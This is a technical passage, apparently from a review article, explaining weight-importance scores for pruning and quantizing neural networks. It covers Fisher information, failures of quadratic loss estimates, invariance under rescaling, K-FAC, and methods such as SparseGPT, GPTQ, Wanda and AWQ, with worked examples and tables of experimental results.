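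The researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a small vision transformer, each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They pruned each network from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, without retraining, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of weights removed, with accuracy measured relative to the unpruned network. A method would score 1 if the network kept its full accuracy until the last weight was removed.

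| Score | Fully connected, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, MNIST | Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Time for transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher alone, Fᵢᵢ | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.484 | 38 s |
| Magnitude, \|wᵢ\| | 0.907 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.678 | 7 s |
| Distance, one-shot | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 37 s |
| Distance, iterative | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.791 | 37 s |
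| Distance, global | 0.930 | 0.892 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 1.6 min |
| Distance, exact path | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.791 | 4.6 days |

Sensitivity alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four cases and about the same in the other. With half its weights removed, the transformer on CIFAR-10 kept 29% of its original accuracy when pruned by Fᵢᵢ and more than 94% when pruned by any of the distance scores. Berman and colleagues trace the Fisher-only score to Optimal Brain Damage, but that method's formula includes wᵢ². The score in the table closest to Optimal Brain Damage is the one-shot distance, which beat magnitude in three of the four cases. The low numbers in the first row are therefore evidence against leaving out the distance, not against Optimal Brain Damage.

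Recomputing F at each step helped a lot on the transformers. Following the path exactly took about 10,000 times as long as the iterative version on those networks and made no measurable difference. The largest network had about 546,000 weights, and the fully connected one classified only 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before pruning. The experiment does not show whether the same ranking of methods holds for language models with billions of weights.

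### Where the quadratic estimate fails

Two loss functions of a single weight w show how wrong the quadratic estimate can be. Both have a minimum of 0 at w = 1 and equal 1 at w = 0, so deleting the weight actually raises the loss by 1.

For L = (w² − 1)², the second derivative is 12w² − 4, which is 8 at w = 1. The predicted increase in loss from setting w to zero is ½ × 8 × 1² = 4, four times the actual increase of 1. The estimate is too high because the loss rises steeply at first but levels off as w approaches zero. A pruning method that used this estimate would keep this weight over others whose removal would raise the loss more.

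For L = (w − 1)⁴, the second derivative is 12(w − 1)², which is zero at w = 1. The predicted increase in loss from removing the weight is therefore zero, so a pruning method that relies on this prediction would remove it first. The prediction is nearly right for small changes, since moving w by 0.1 adds only 0.0001 to the loss, but removing the weight moves w from 1 to 0, which adds 1.

A second-order estimate can also be far too low when the curvature is small but not zero. If the loss is L = 0.01(w − 1)² + (w − 1)⁴, the estimate predicts that changing w from 1 to 0 will raise the loss by 0.01, but the actual increase is 1.01.

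Using F along the whole path gives the correct estimate in both of the original examples. Each loss is the squared error of a single output f, with f = w² and target 1 in one case, and f = (w − 1)² and target 0 in the other. If the loss is the negative log-probability of a Gaussian model (up to a constant), then F = 2(df/dw)², and the length of the path to w = 0 is √2 times the change in f. Since f changes by 1 in both cases, the length is √2, and half its square is 1, the true increase in loss.

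The correction is sometimes only approximate. For the confident one-weight classifier of the previous section, the quadratic formula gave 0.044 instead of the correct 0.68. The path length is 1.47, and half its square is 1.08, which is too high but closer.

The exact path made so little difference in the experiments of Berman and colleagues that errors like these may be rare in their networks, or may affect most weights similarly and leave the ranking unchanged. Most single weights in a large network also have a much smaller effect than the only weight in a model. But their result is for average accuracy over ten classes, which a few badly misjudged weights would hardly change.

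### Degenerate solutions and the local learning coefficient

A trained network is at a degenerate solution if its weights can move in some direction without any second-order change in the loss. This is true at w = 1 when the loss is (w − 1)⁴, and also when a weight has no effect on the loss. The Hessian is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models with such solutions and has a measure that can.

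Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this measure by counting nearby weights that work almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For one weight:

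| Loss near w = 1 | Second derivative at w = 1 | Width of the region when ε falls 16-fold | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w − 1)² | 2 | shrinks 4-fold | 1/2 |
| (w − 1)⁴ | 0 | shrinks 2-fold | 1/4 |
| 0 for every w | 0 | does not change | 0 |

If the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, λ is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature (the rank of the Hessian). Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this fails when the loss is quartic in some direction or when the set of best solutions crosses itself, so they count a network's effective parameters as 2λ. They compute λ from the behavioral loss at a chosen ε instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero.

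Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank of the Hessian is never more than 2λ. One of their examples is a linear model with 26 weights, arranged as a 10 × 2 matrix multiplied by a 2 × 3 matrix. They compare two settings of the weights that compute exactly the same function and have 2λ = 14. The rank is 14 at one setting but 12 at the other, because part of the loss there is higher than second order. The Fisher matrix also leaves out this higher-order part, because it equals the Hessian when the model matches the data distribution exactly.

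The local learning coefficient, λ, is a single number for a whole solution and describes the loss only close to that solution, so it does not measure how much the loss would rise if a particular weight were set to zero. For example, the losses (w − 1)⁴ and 100(w − 1)⁴ both have λ = 1/4 at w = 1, but setting w to zero raises the first by 1 and the second by 100.

The local learning coefficient is hard to measure. Lau and colleagues estimate it by taking random, noisy training steps that stay near the trained weights, averaging the loss over those steps, and multiplying its increase over the loss at the trained weights by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. Their estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights with no nonlinear functions between layers, for which the true values are known from theory. The true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so comparing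 estimates between similar models is safer than relying on the individual values.

There is some evidence that the coefficient λ can help estimate how far a model as a whole can be compressed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared λ with how much quantization or low-rank compression a model could take before its loss rose by a set amount. They tested Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many stages of training. Models with larger λ were generally harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Other methods are still needed to choose which weights to remove.

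### Removing many weights at once

Even if the loss were exactly quadratic, adding up scores could give the wrong answer. Deleting a set of weights S without adjusting the others costs

½ Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the weights in S and the second over the pairs in S. Deleting 1,000 weights involves 1,000 individual terms and 499,500 pairs, so even weak interactions can add up to more than all the individual scores.

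In the three-weight example, the Optimal Brain Damage scores of w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.0, but deleting both raises the loss by 1.9. The Optimal Brain Surgeon scores add up to only 0.19, because each is calculated with the other weight still available to compensate. If w₂ were −1 instead of 1, deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.1, since their effects would largely cancel. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives the same warning about rankings based on first derivatives, that two weights can have a large joint effect despite small scores or be partly redundant despite large ones.

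Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for these interactions if it deletes one weight at a time and updates the rest. Deleting w₁ raises the loss by 0.095, and the update changes w₂ to 1.9. Deleting w₂ then raises the loss by another 1.805, for the correct total of 1.9. But the method picks the weight whose deletion raises the loss least at each step and never reconsiders earlier choices, and deleting one weight at a time is slow for a large network.

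Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, look for a set of weights such that the effects of removing them cancel as far as possible. Finding the best set is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so they start from a partly random selection of small weights and swap deleted weights for kept ones whenever this lowers the quadratic estimate by enough. They then update all the remaining weights in one pass. The selection method did better than its competitors when most of the weights were removed, which is when interactions between weights should matter most. However, the quadratic approximation it depends on is also least reliable then.

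Another difficulty is that a network's redundancy may not belong to particular weights. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained small "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They counted how many directions in weight space they had to keep to recover the student's performance, taking the directions of highest curvature first. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, each extra neuron added 21 parameters but only 1.7 necessary directions, compared with 10.8 before that point. But the number of weights they had to keep continued to grow, whether they pruned by magnitude, by Optimal Brain Damage or by removing whole neurons.

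The extra capacity was therefore mostly unnecessary, but a typical redundant direction combined many weights, and deleting any one of them still did damage. Keeping only the important directions would not directly save memory, because storing each direction takes as many numbers as the network has weights. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer after pruning, much of the gap between the two counts disappeared, so some of the damage attributed to missing weights came from leaving the remaining ones unadjusted.

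## Importance scores when the same network is rewritten

Different sets of weights can define the same function. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(u·x + b) and passes the result on through outgoing weights v. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying u and b by α and dividing v by α changes the weights but leaves the network's output the same for every input. A score for how much a weight matters to the network's predictions should therefore be the same in both versions.

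### A rescaled network

Suppose a network has one input x, which is always positive and has E[x²] = 1, and two hidden units:

y = v₁ReLU(u₁x) + v₂ReLU(u₂x), with u₁ = v₁ = 2 and u₂ = v₂ = 1.

The first unit contributes 4x to the output and the second contributes x. If y is the mean of a Gaussian output distribution with variance 1, Fᵢᵢ is the mean squared derivative of y with respect to weight i. Setting α = 10 for the first unit changes u₁ to 20 and v₁ to 0.2.

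| Weight | Magnitude, before → after | Fᵢᵢ, before → after | Fᵢᵢwᵢ², before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 → 20 | 4 → 0.04 | 16 → 16 |
| v₁ | 2 → 0.2 | 4 → 400 | 16 → 16 |
| u₂ | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| v₂ | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Before the rescaling, the second unit's weights rank lowest by both magnitude and Fᵢᵢ, and deleting either one removes a fifth of the output. After the rescaling, v₁ has the smallest magnitude and u₁ has the smallest Fᵢᵢ, but deleting either one removes the first unit, which produces four fifths of the output. The rescaling does not change the product Fᵢᵢwᵢ², and half of this product is exactly the KL divergence that deleting wᵢ causes.

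Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that when the weights w are rescaled to Dw, where D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, the curvature matrix C becomes D⁻¹CD⁻¹. They use the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix for C, which equals F for the usual classification and Gaussian losses, and show that K-FAC follows the same rule. Fᵢᵢ therefore changes by a factor of α⁻² for incoming weights and α² for outgoing ones, while wᵢ² changes by the inverse factor, so Fᵢᵢwᵢ² stays the same. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove the same invariance for the Optimal Brain Damage score ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², having found no earlier proof. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) is also unchanged, because [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ changes by the same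 factor as wᵢ².

Approximating the diagonal of H can make the score lose this invariance to scaling. A common way to estimate the diagonal is to draw a vector r of random signs and compute rᵢ(Hr)ᵢ. This equals Hᵢᵢ plus terms rᵢrⱼHᵢⱼ that average to zero over many draws. With a single draw those terms remain, and Gonon and colleagues show that the resulting score depends on the scaling.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of a curvature matrix, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, causes a similar problem unless the constant is converted along with the matrix. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured the resulting error for activations in the language model Pythia-410M. Picozzi computed the change in an activation that achieves a given effect while disturbing the output as little as possible, then repeated the calculation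 after an invertible linear change of the activation coordinates. Converting the constant gave the same answer to about 12 decimal places, while adding a new constant in the new coordinates gave a median relative error of 1.23, meaning the error was typically larger than the answer.

Scores from squared gradients avoid both problems. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight wᵢ on one example, rescaling does not change gᵢwᵢ, regardless of which label is used to compute the gradient. Scores from the empirical Fisher therefore pass this test even though the empirical Fisher is biased, so passing is not evidence that a score is accurate.

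### Fisher length and Čencov's theorem

Rescaling is one case of a more general fact. Suppose new coordinates φ describe the same models as the weights θ, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. A small step δ_φ in the new coordinates corresponds to the step δ_θ = Kδ_φ in the old ones. By the chain rule, gradients satisfy ∇_φ log p = Kᵀ∇_θ log p, and averaging their outer products gives F_φ = KᵀF_θK. Therefore

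δ_φᵀF_φδ_φ = δ_φᵀKᵀF_θKδ_φ = δ_θᵀF_θδ_θ.

This holds for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, but only for infinitesimally small steps. Adding up these steps extends it to the length of a whole path, so Berman and colleagues can define a distance to zero that does not depend on the model's parameterization.

But any matrix M that measures squared length as δᵀMδ has this property if one converts it to KᵀMK. For example, one could start with the identity matrix for one set of weights, convert it at every change of coordinates, and get consistent but arbitrary lengths. The argument for using F in particular relies on a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Čencov (also spelled Chentsov).

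The theorem uses a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that loses no information about which model produced them. If a coin lands heads with probability q and is tossed twice, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for q, because the order of the tosses adds no information about q. A reasonable measure of the distance between two values of q should therefore be the same whether one records the order or only the count.

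At q = 0.9, the Fisher information about q is 22.2 whether the order is recorded or only the count. The ordinary squared distance between the lists of probabilities, per unit of squared change in q, rises from 4.56 with the order recorded to 5.84 with only the count.

Čencov proved that, up to a constant factor, Fisher information gives the only measure of small distances that is defined for all models with finitely many outcomes and stays the same under every sufficient statistic. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates the theorem in modern information-geometric terms. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) compares later versions, including one for smooth densities that requires invariance only under smooth relabellings of the data.

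The theorem is about distances between whole distributions, so it does not determine how to divide a distance among individual weights. It also does not determine which inputs to average over when a network predicts y from x. Importance scores computed on English text and on computer code can therefore differ, even when both come from exact Fisher matrices.

### Rotations, eigenvectors and cubes

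**Rotation.** When two weight matrices multiply each other with no nonlinear function in between, only their product W₂W₁ affects the network's output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, including a rotation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind. One occurs in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Standard attention uses its query and key vectors only through their products, so a matching change to the keys can undo any invertible linear change to the queries. Language models without ReLU can therefore also have many equivalent sets of weights.

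Diagonal scores change when the weight axes are rotated. In the earlier classifier with logit (w₁ + w₂)x, every entry of F equals f, so if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, each weight has the score f. Rotating the axes to a = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 makes F diagonal, with entries 2f and 0. The scores of a and b are both zero, because a is already zero and b has no effect on the logit. Both sets of scores are correct, because deleting w₁ alone changes the logit and setting a or b to zero does not.

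A pruning score should give the same result after a network is rescaled, but there is no reason to expect this after a rotation. Rescaling keeps zero weights at zero and nonzero weights nonzero, so deleting a weight is the same operation in both networks. Rotation mixes weights, so deleting one entry of a rotated matrix removes a combination of the original weights.

**Eigenvalues and eigenvectors.** Rotating the coordinates rotates the eigenvectors of F in the same way and leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Other linear changes alter both. In the example with two hidden units, the rescaling raises the only nonzero eigenvalue of F from 10 to 402. It also raises v₁'s share of the eigenvector's squared length from 40%, the same as u₁'s, to 99.5%. The number of nonzero eigenvalues stays the same, but a ranking of directions by curvature, like the one Matveev and colleagues used to count necessary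 directions, depends partly on the scaling.

**Cubes.** The score Fᵢᵢwᵢ² survives rescaling, but it does not survive every change of coordinates. Suppose one describes a weight by its cube, c = w³. Then dw/dc = 1/(3w²), so

F_cc c² = (F_ww/9w⁴)·w⁶ = F_ww w²/9.

The score computed in c is one-ninth of the score computed in w, although setting either to zero makes the same deletion. The invariance proof covers only infinitesimal steps, and deletion is a finite step. If F is constant along the path in w, the path to zero has length √F·|w| whether it is measured in w or in c.

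The same factor appears in statistics. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), which prunes mathematical formulas fitted to data, measures the distance from a fitted model to a constraint c(θ) = 0 by

d² = c²/(∇cᵀF⁻¹∇c).

This is the Wald statistic, a standard test of whether the constraint holds. Choosing c = wᵢ gives twice the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, with F in place of H. Choosing c = wᵢ³ expresses the same constraint, wᵢ = 0, but gives a result one-ninth as large. Engineers rarely store weights as cubes, so this has little practical effect, but it shows that these scores approximate a distance that does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

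### Scores that use activations

Wanda's score is |wᵢⱼ| times the norm of input j. If input j grows by a factor of α and the weights applied to it shrink by the same factor, the score stays the same. But multiplying all the weights into output unit i by α multiplies all of that unit's scores by α, which preserves the ranking within the unit but not across units. In the example, the score of v₁ is 4 in both versions, but the score of u₁ rises from 2 to 20 while that of u₂ stays at 1. Sun and colleagues compare weights only within an output unit, so this weakness does not affect their results, but it would affect anyone who used the scores to decide how many weights each unit should keep.

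Methods that compress a layer by keeping only some directions of W often rank those directions by singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Two variants use second-moment summaries by taking the singular values of WA^{1/2} or G^{1/2}WA^{1/2} instead, where A^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix whose square is A.

Suppose the layer's input x becomes Px and its output y becomes Qy, where P and Q are invertible and the neighbouring layers compensate. Then

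W → QWP⁻¹, A → PAPᵀ, G → Q⁻ᵀGQ⁻¹.

The squared singular values of G^{1/2}WA^{1/2} are eigenvalues of GWAWᵀ. Under the change of coordinates, this matrix becomes Q⁻ᵀ(GWAWᵀ)Qᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the singular values do not depend on the coordinates of either the input or the output. Without G, the matrix is WAWᵀ, which becomes QWAWᵀQᵀ. This does not depend on P, but it still depends on Q, so the eigenvalues generally change unless Q is a rotation or reflection. With a single input and output, making the output y ten times larger multiplies |w|√A by ten but leaves √G·|w|·√A unchanged, because the gradient at the output becomes ten times smaller.

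Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applies the same test to the removal of whole hidden units. The method replaces a unit's activation aⱼ with a constant and adds the constant's effect to the biases of the next layer. If that layer produces the logits, the best constant is the mean of aⱼ, and the mean squared change in the logits is

Var(aⱼ)·‖Wⱼ‖²,

where Wⱼ is the vector of the unit's outgoing weights. Rescaling multiplies the variance by α² and divides the squared norm by α², so the score does not change. An existing method, variance-based pruning, ranks units by Var(aⱼ) alone and so depends on the scaling.

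Asiaee rescaled the hidden units of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to select half of its 256 units to keep, before and after the rescaling. The overlap between the two selections, measured as the number of units in both divided by the number in either, was 1.000 for the new score, as it must be algebraically. It was 0.346 for variance and 0.359 for magnitude, close to the roughly 0.333 expected from two random selections. Even with factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap fell to 0.371 for variance and 0.378 for magnitude.

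The advantage was much smaller on the networks as trained. To compare a pruned network with the original, Asiaee copied internal activations from one input's run into another's and checked whether the two networks still chose the same class. With half the units removed, they agreed 67.5% of the time using the new score and 66.6% using variance, which was not a significant difference. A separate test on a small vision transformer cannot show which score is better, because every method finished within 0.7 points of the original 84.6% accuracy after further training, and deleting units at random gave the highest single result.

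### A score based on paths

Gonon and colleagues propose a score that is invariant under rescaling and needs no data. For each path from an input to an output, they multiply the magnitudes of the weights along it. A weight's score is the sum of these products over all the paths that contain it. In the example, u₁ and v₁ lie on a single path, so each has a score of 2 × 2 = 4 before the rescaling and 20 × 0.2 = 4 after it.

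ResNet-18, an image network with 12 million weights, has about 10⁵³ paths, far too many to list one by one (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026, *Path-conditioned training*). But a forward pass with every weight replaced by its absolute value gives the sum over all paths, and differentiating that sum gives every weight's score at once. This takes 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18. Deleting a set of weights cannot change the output by more than the sum of their scores times the largest input value (or times 1, if all the inputs are smaller than 1).

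The guarantee covers every possible input, so it can be very loose for the inputs that occur in practice. A path can have a high score even if no real input activates it. The theory also leaves out attention, so it does not yet apply to transformers.

Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and pruned it by path score and by magnitude. They repeated the magnitude pruning after multiplying channels in the trained network by randomly chosen factors of 1, 128 or 4,096, with matching changes elsewhere to keep the network's function the same. They then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, so the scores affected only which weights were kept. The table gives the final accuracies. The unpruned network reached 67.7%.

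| Weights removed | Path score | Magnitude, as trained | Magnitude, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Magnitude fails badly in the last column, but networks do not normally contain random factors of 4,096. On the network as trained, magnitude did slightly better than the path score at every pruning level.

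### Does training make magnitude meaningful?

A defender of magnitude pruning can reply that training does not pick a scaling at random. Most networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling a unit changes its part of that sum to

α²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/α²,

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. In the example, the first unit's squared weights add up to 8 in the original version and 400.04 in the rescaled one, so weight decay favours the original. When every unit in that network is balanced in this way, |u| = |v| = √(uv), and magnitude ranks the weights in the same order as Fᵢᵢwᵢ².

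Training tends to keep units balanced even without weight decay. In a ReLU network, gradient descent with very small steps preserves ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² for each unit, if u includes the bias, so a unit that starts nearly balanced stays that way. Lebeurrier and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, two networks that compute the same function but start with different scalings can train differently.

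This defence is limited because weight decay cannot determine which individual weights are large in two-layer linear networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that, in these networks, the solutions with the smallest total squared weight are balanced and unique up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. A rotation changes the magnitudes of individual weights but not the sum of their squares, so weight decay does not favour one rotation over another.

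Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations to a standard size, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant does not change the output, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. A penalty on weight size would by itself shrink those incoming weights indefinitely, so their size depends on other details of training.

One could also apply a standard scaling after training. Pal and Rai balance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights before they estimate a network's uncertainty. Doing the same before magnitude pruning would undo any arbitrary rescaling, but the ranking would then depend on the balancing rule, which is a convention.

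The experiments support a modest version of the defence. The most direct evidence is from ResNet-18, where magnitude worked well at the scaling training produced and failed when only the scaling changed. Magnitude also beat Fᵢᵢ alone in three of the four tests by Berman and colleagues, although neither score is invariant.

Wanda, which multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of its input, outperforms magnitude pruning in LLaMA-7B. This suggests that training had not evened out input sizes enough for magnitude alone to be a good guide to which weights matter.

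## Activation covariance in pruning and quantization

Several popular compression methods, including Wanda, use a model's activations but not its gradients. They delete or round weights in ways meant to keep each layer's output close to the original. The mean squared change in that output depends on the data only through the activation covariance A. This measure also follows from Fisher information after two approximations, both of which discard information that can matter.

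### From Fisher information to layerwise error

Take a layer y = Wx and a single token, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to y. The weight Wᵢⱼ contributes Wᵢⱼxⱼ to yᵢ, so its gradient is gᵢxⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is gxᵀ. The Fisher entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of gᵢgₖxⱼxₗ. Together these entries form the layer's block of F:

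F_W = E[ggᵀ ⊗ xxᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, whose entries are all the products of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. If W changes by D, the estimated KL divergence is ½E[(gᵀDx)²], where Dx is the change in the layer's output on one token and gᵀDx is, to first order, the resulting change in the log-probability.

K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

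E[ggᵀ ⊗ xxᵀ] ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[xxᵀ] = G ⊗ A.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it represents the block with 33.6 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The block is also easy to invert, because the inverse of G ⊗ A is G⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains where this structure comes from and covers several versions of the method.

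K-FAC's approximation is exact if the gradients g and inputs x are independent. Martens and Grosse call it "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. It doesn't capture whether tokens with large inputs also have large gradients. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and both x and g equal 2 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest. If they are nonzero on the same tokens, the true average of g²x² is 8. If they are nonzero on opposite halves, it is 0. In both cases, K-FAC multiplies the average of g² by the average of x² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. The relative error can be much larger for rare events. If x and g both equal 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, K-FAC gives 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

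Martens and Grosse show that the error vanishes when activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian and the labels come from the model. Large language models have a few extreme activations, so their activations are far from Gaussian. They also reuse W at every token, so the exact gradient for a passage is the sum of gxᵀ over its tokens. Merullo and colleagues average over tokens separately, as is common, which also drops the products between different tokens.

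The other approximation replaces G with the identity matrix. K-FAC estimates the KL divergence as ½tr(GDADᵀ), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without G, and dropping the ½, this becomes

tr(DADᵀ) = E‖Dx‖² = E‖(W − W′)x‖²,

where W′ = W + D is the compressed matrix. This is the layerwise reconstruction error. *OptRot* (2025) derives it in the same way and warns that the approximation can be inaccurate. It treats an error in an output that the rest of the network ignores the same as an error that changes the prediction.

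The calculation needs no gradients, and each row of W becomes a separate problem. But the result measures the change in one layer's output, not in the model's predictions.

| Summary | Estimated cost of changing W by D (without the ½) | What it newly discards |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher block for one layer | E[(gᵀDx)²] | Interactions between layers; higher-order effects |
| K-FAC | tr(GDADᵀ) | Whether large inputs and large gradients occur on the same tokens |
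| Layerwise error | tr(DADᵀ) | Which outputs matter, and which errors cancel later |
| Diagonal of A | Σ Dᵢⱼ² E[xⱼ²] | Correlations between inputs |

### Two identical inputs

Suppose an output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights equal 1 and the two inputs are always identical, with mean square 1. All four entries of the activation covariance matrix A are then 1. Deleting w₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1. If w₂ is also raised to 2, the error is 0 because the output is unchanged on every token.

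The diagonal of A cannot show this, because it would be the same if the two inputs were unrelated. If we add a third weight of 0.5 on an independent input with mean square 1, the squared diagonal scores are 1, 1 and 0.25, so pruning by these scores removes the third weight. That is the right choice if the other weights must stay fixed, but deleting w₁ is better if they can change.

### SparseGPT and GPTQ

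SparseGPT and GPTQ apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. The Hessian of the layerwise error is proportional to A and is the same for every row of W. The error is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula gives the best adjustment for each deletion, however large the weight.

An exact solution takes a lot of computation because each row generally loses different weights and so needs its own matrix inverse, which means 4,096 inverses for the layer above. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this by working through the columns of W from left to right. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only weights further to the right to compensate. The set of adjustable columns is then the same in every row, so all the rows can share one sequence of inverses. For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, the work falls from about d⁴ operations to d³.

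The algorithm chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, using Optimal Brain Surgeon scores calculated on the assumption that only weights not yet fixed can change to compensate. In the three-weight example, with 0.01 added to the diagonal of A to make it invertible, the scores are 0.02 for w₁, 1.01 for w₂ and 0.25 for the third weight. The score for w₂ is high because w₁ is already fixed when the algorithm reaches w₂, so w₁ can't compensate for its deletion. When the algorithm deletes w₁, it raises w₂ to 1.99 to compensate, which leaves an actual error of 0.0001.

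Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, had already used the same column-by-column procedure for quantization. GPTQ rounds each weight to a fixed grid instead of setting it to zero, then adjusts the weights to its right to make up for the rounding error:

δ = −((w_q − round(w_q))/[H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹).

Suppose both weights on the identical inputs are 1.4 and the grid is the whole numbers. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives 1, so the total is 2 instead of 2.8, and the squared error is 0.64. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1 and raises the second to about 1.8, which rounds to 2. The total is then 3, and the squared error is 0.04.

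An earlier method chose which weight to round next by its error. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order was usually almost as good, which lets all rows share the same inverses. GPTQ also computes each block's inputs after rounding the blocks before it, so A describes the activations of the compressed model.

These methods made it practical to compress the largest open models of their time on a single GPU in about four hours. After SparseGPT deleted half its weights, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 8.21, compared with 8.35 for the original and about 43,000 after magnitude pruning. When GPTQ stored the same model's weights in 3 bits each, the model had a perplexity of 8.68, compared with about 7,300 after simple rounding.

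### Wanda and AWQ

Wanda's score follows from SparseGPT's if we drop the constant added to A and keep only A's diagonal. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score, w²/[A⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, then equals the square of Wanda's score, w²E[xⱼ²], up to a constant factor. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row and leaves the others unchanged. It needs no matrix inverse, and computing its scores can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

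In the original tests, Wanda lost little accuracy by ignoring the correlations between inputs. With half the weights removed, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy was only 0.7 points higher with SparseGPT, and the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly better with Wanda. SparseGPT had a clearer advantage on LLaMA-7B, 50.6% to 48.5%, when two weights in every group of four had to be zero to suit the hardware.

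AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also avoids matrix inverses. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) began by keeping 1% of a model's input channels at 16 bits and rounding the remaining weights to 3 bits. (A channel is one input coordinate together with its column of weights.) Rounding all the weights of OPT-6.7B raised its perplexity from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping the channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced perplexity to 11.4, while keeping those with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.4.

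Mixing two precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects important channels by rescaling them. It multiplies a column of weights by s before rounding and divides the matching input by s. Without rounding, this would leave the layer's output unchanged. If the grid step is 1, a weight of 1.4 rounds to 1, an error of 0.4. Doubled to 2.8, it rounds to 3, and halving the input makes the effective weight 1.5, an error of 0.1. On average, doubling a weight halves its effective rounding error as long as the grid step stays the same.

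The quantization step depends on the largest weight in a group, so too much scaling makes the grid coarser for the other weights. When Lin and colleagues scaled the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 11.9 with s = 2 but 12.4 with s = 4. AWQ therefore sets each channel's scale to its average activation magnitude raised to a power α, and searches between 0 and 1 for the α with the lowest layerwise error.

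The table lists the inputs, computation and output of each method for a layer with d inputs and d outputs. All the methods start from the original weights and a calibration set.

| Method | What it uses from the data | Main computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | A | About d³ operations | Some weights zero, the rest adjusted |
| GPTQ | A | About d³ operations | Low-precision weights with compensated rounding |
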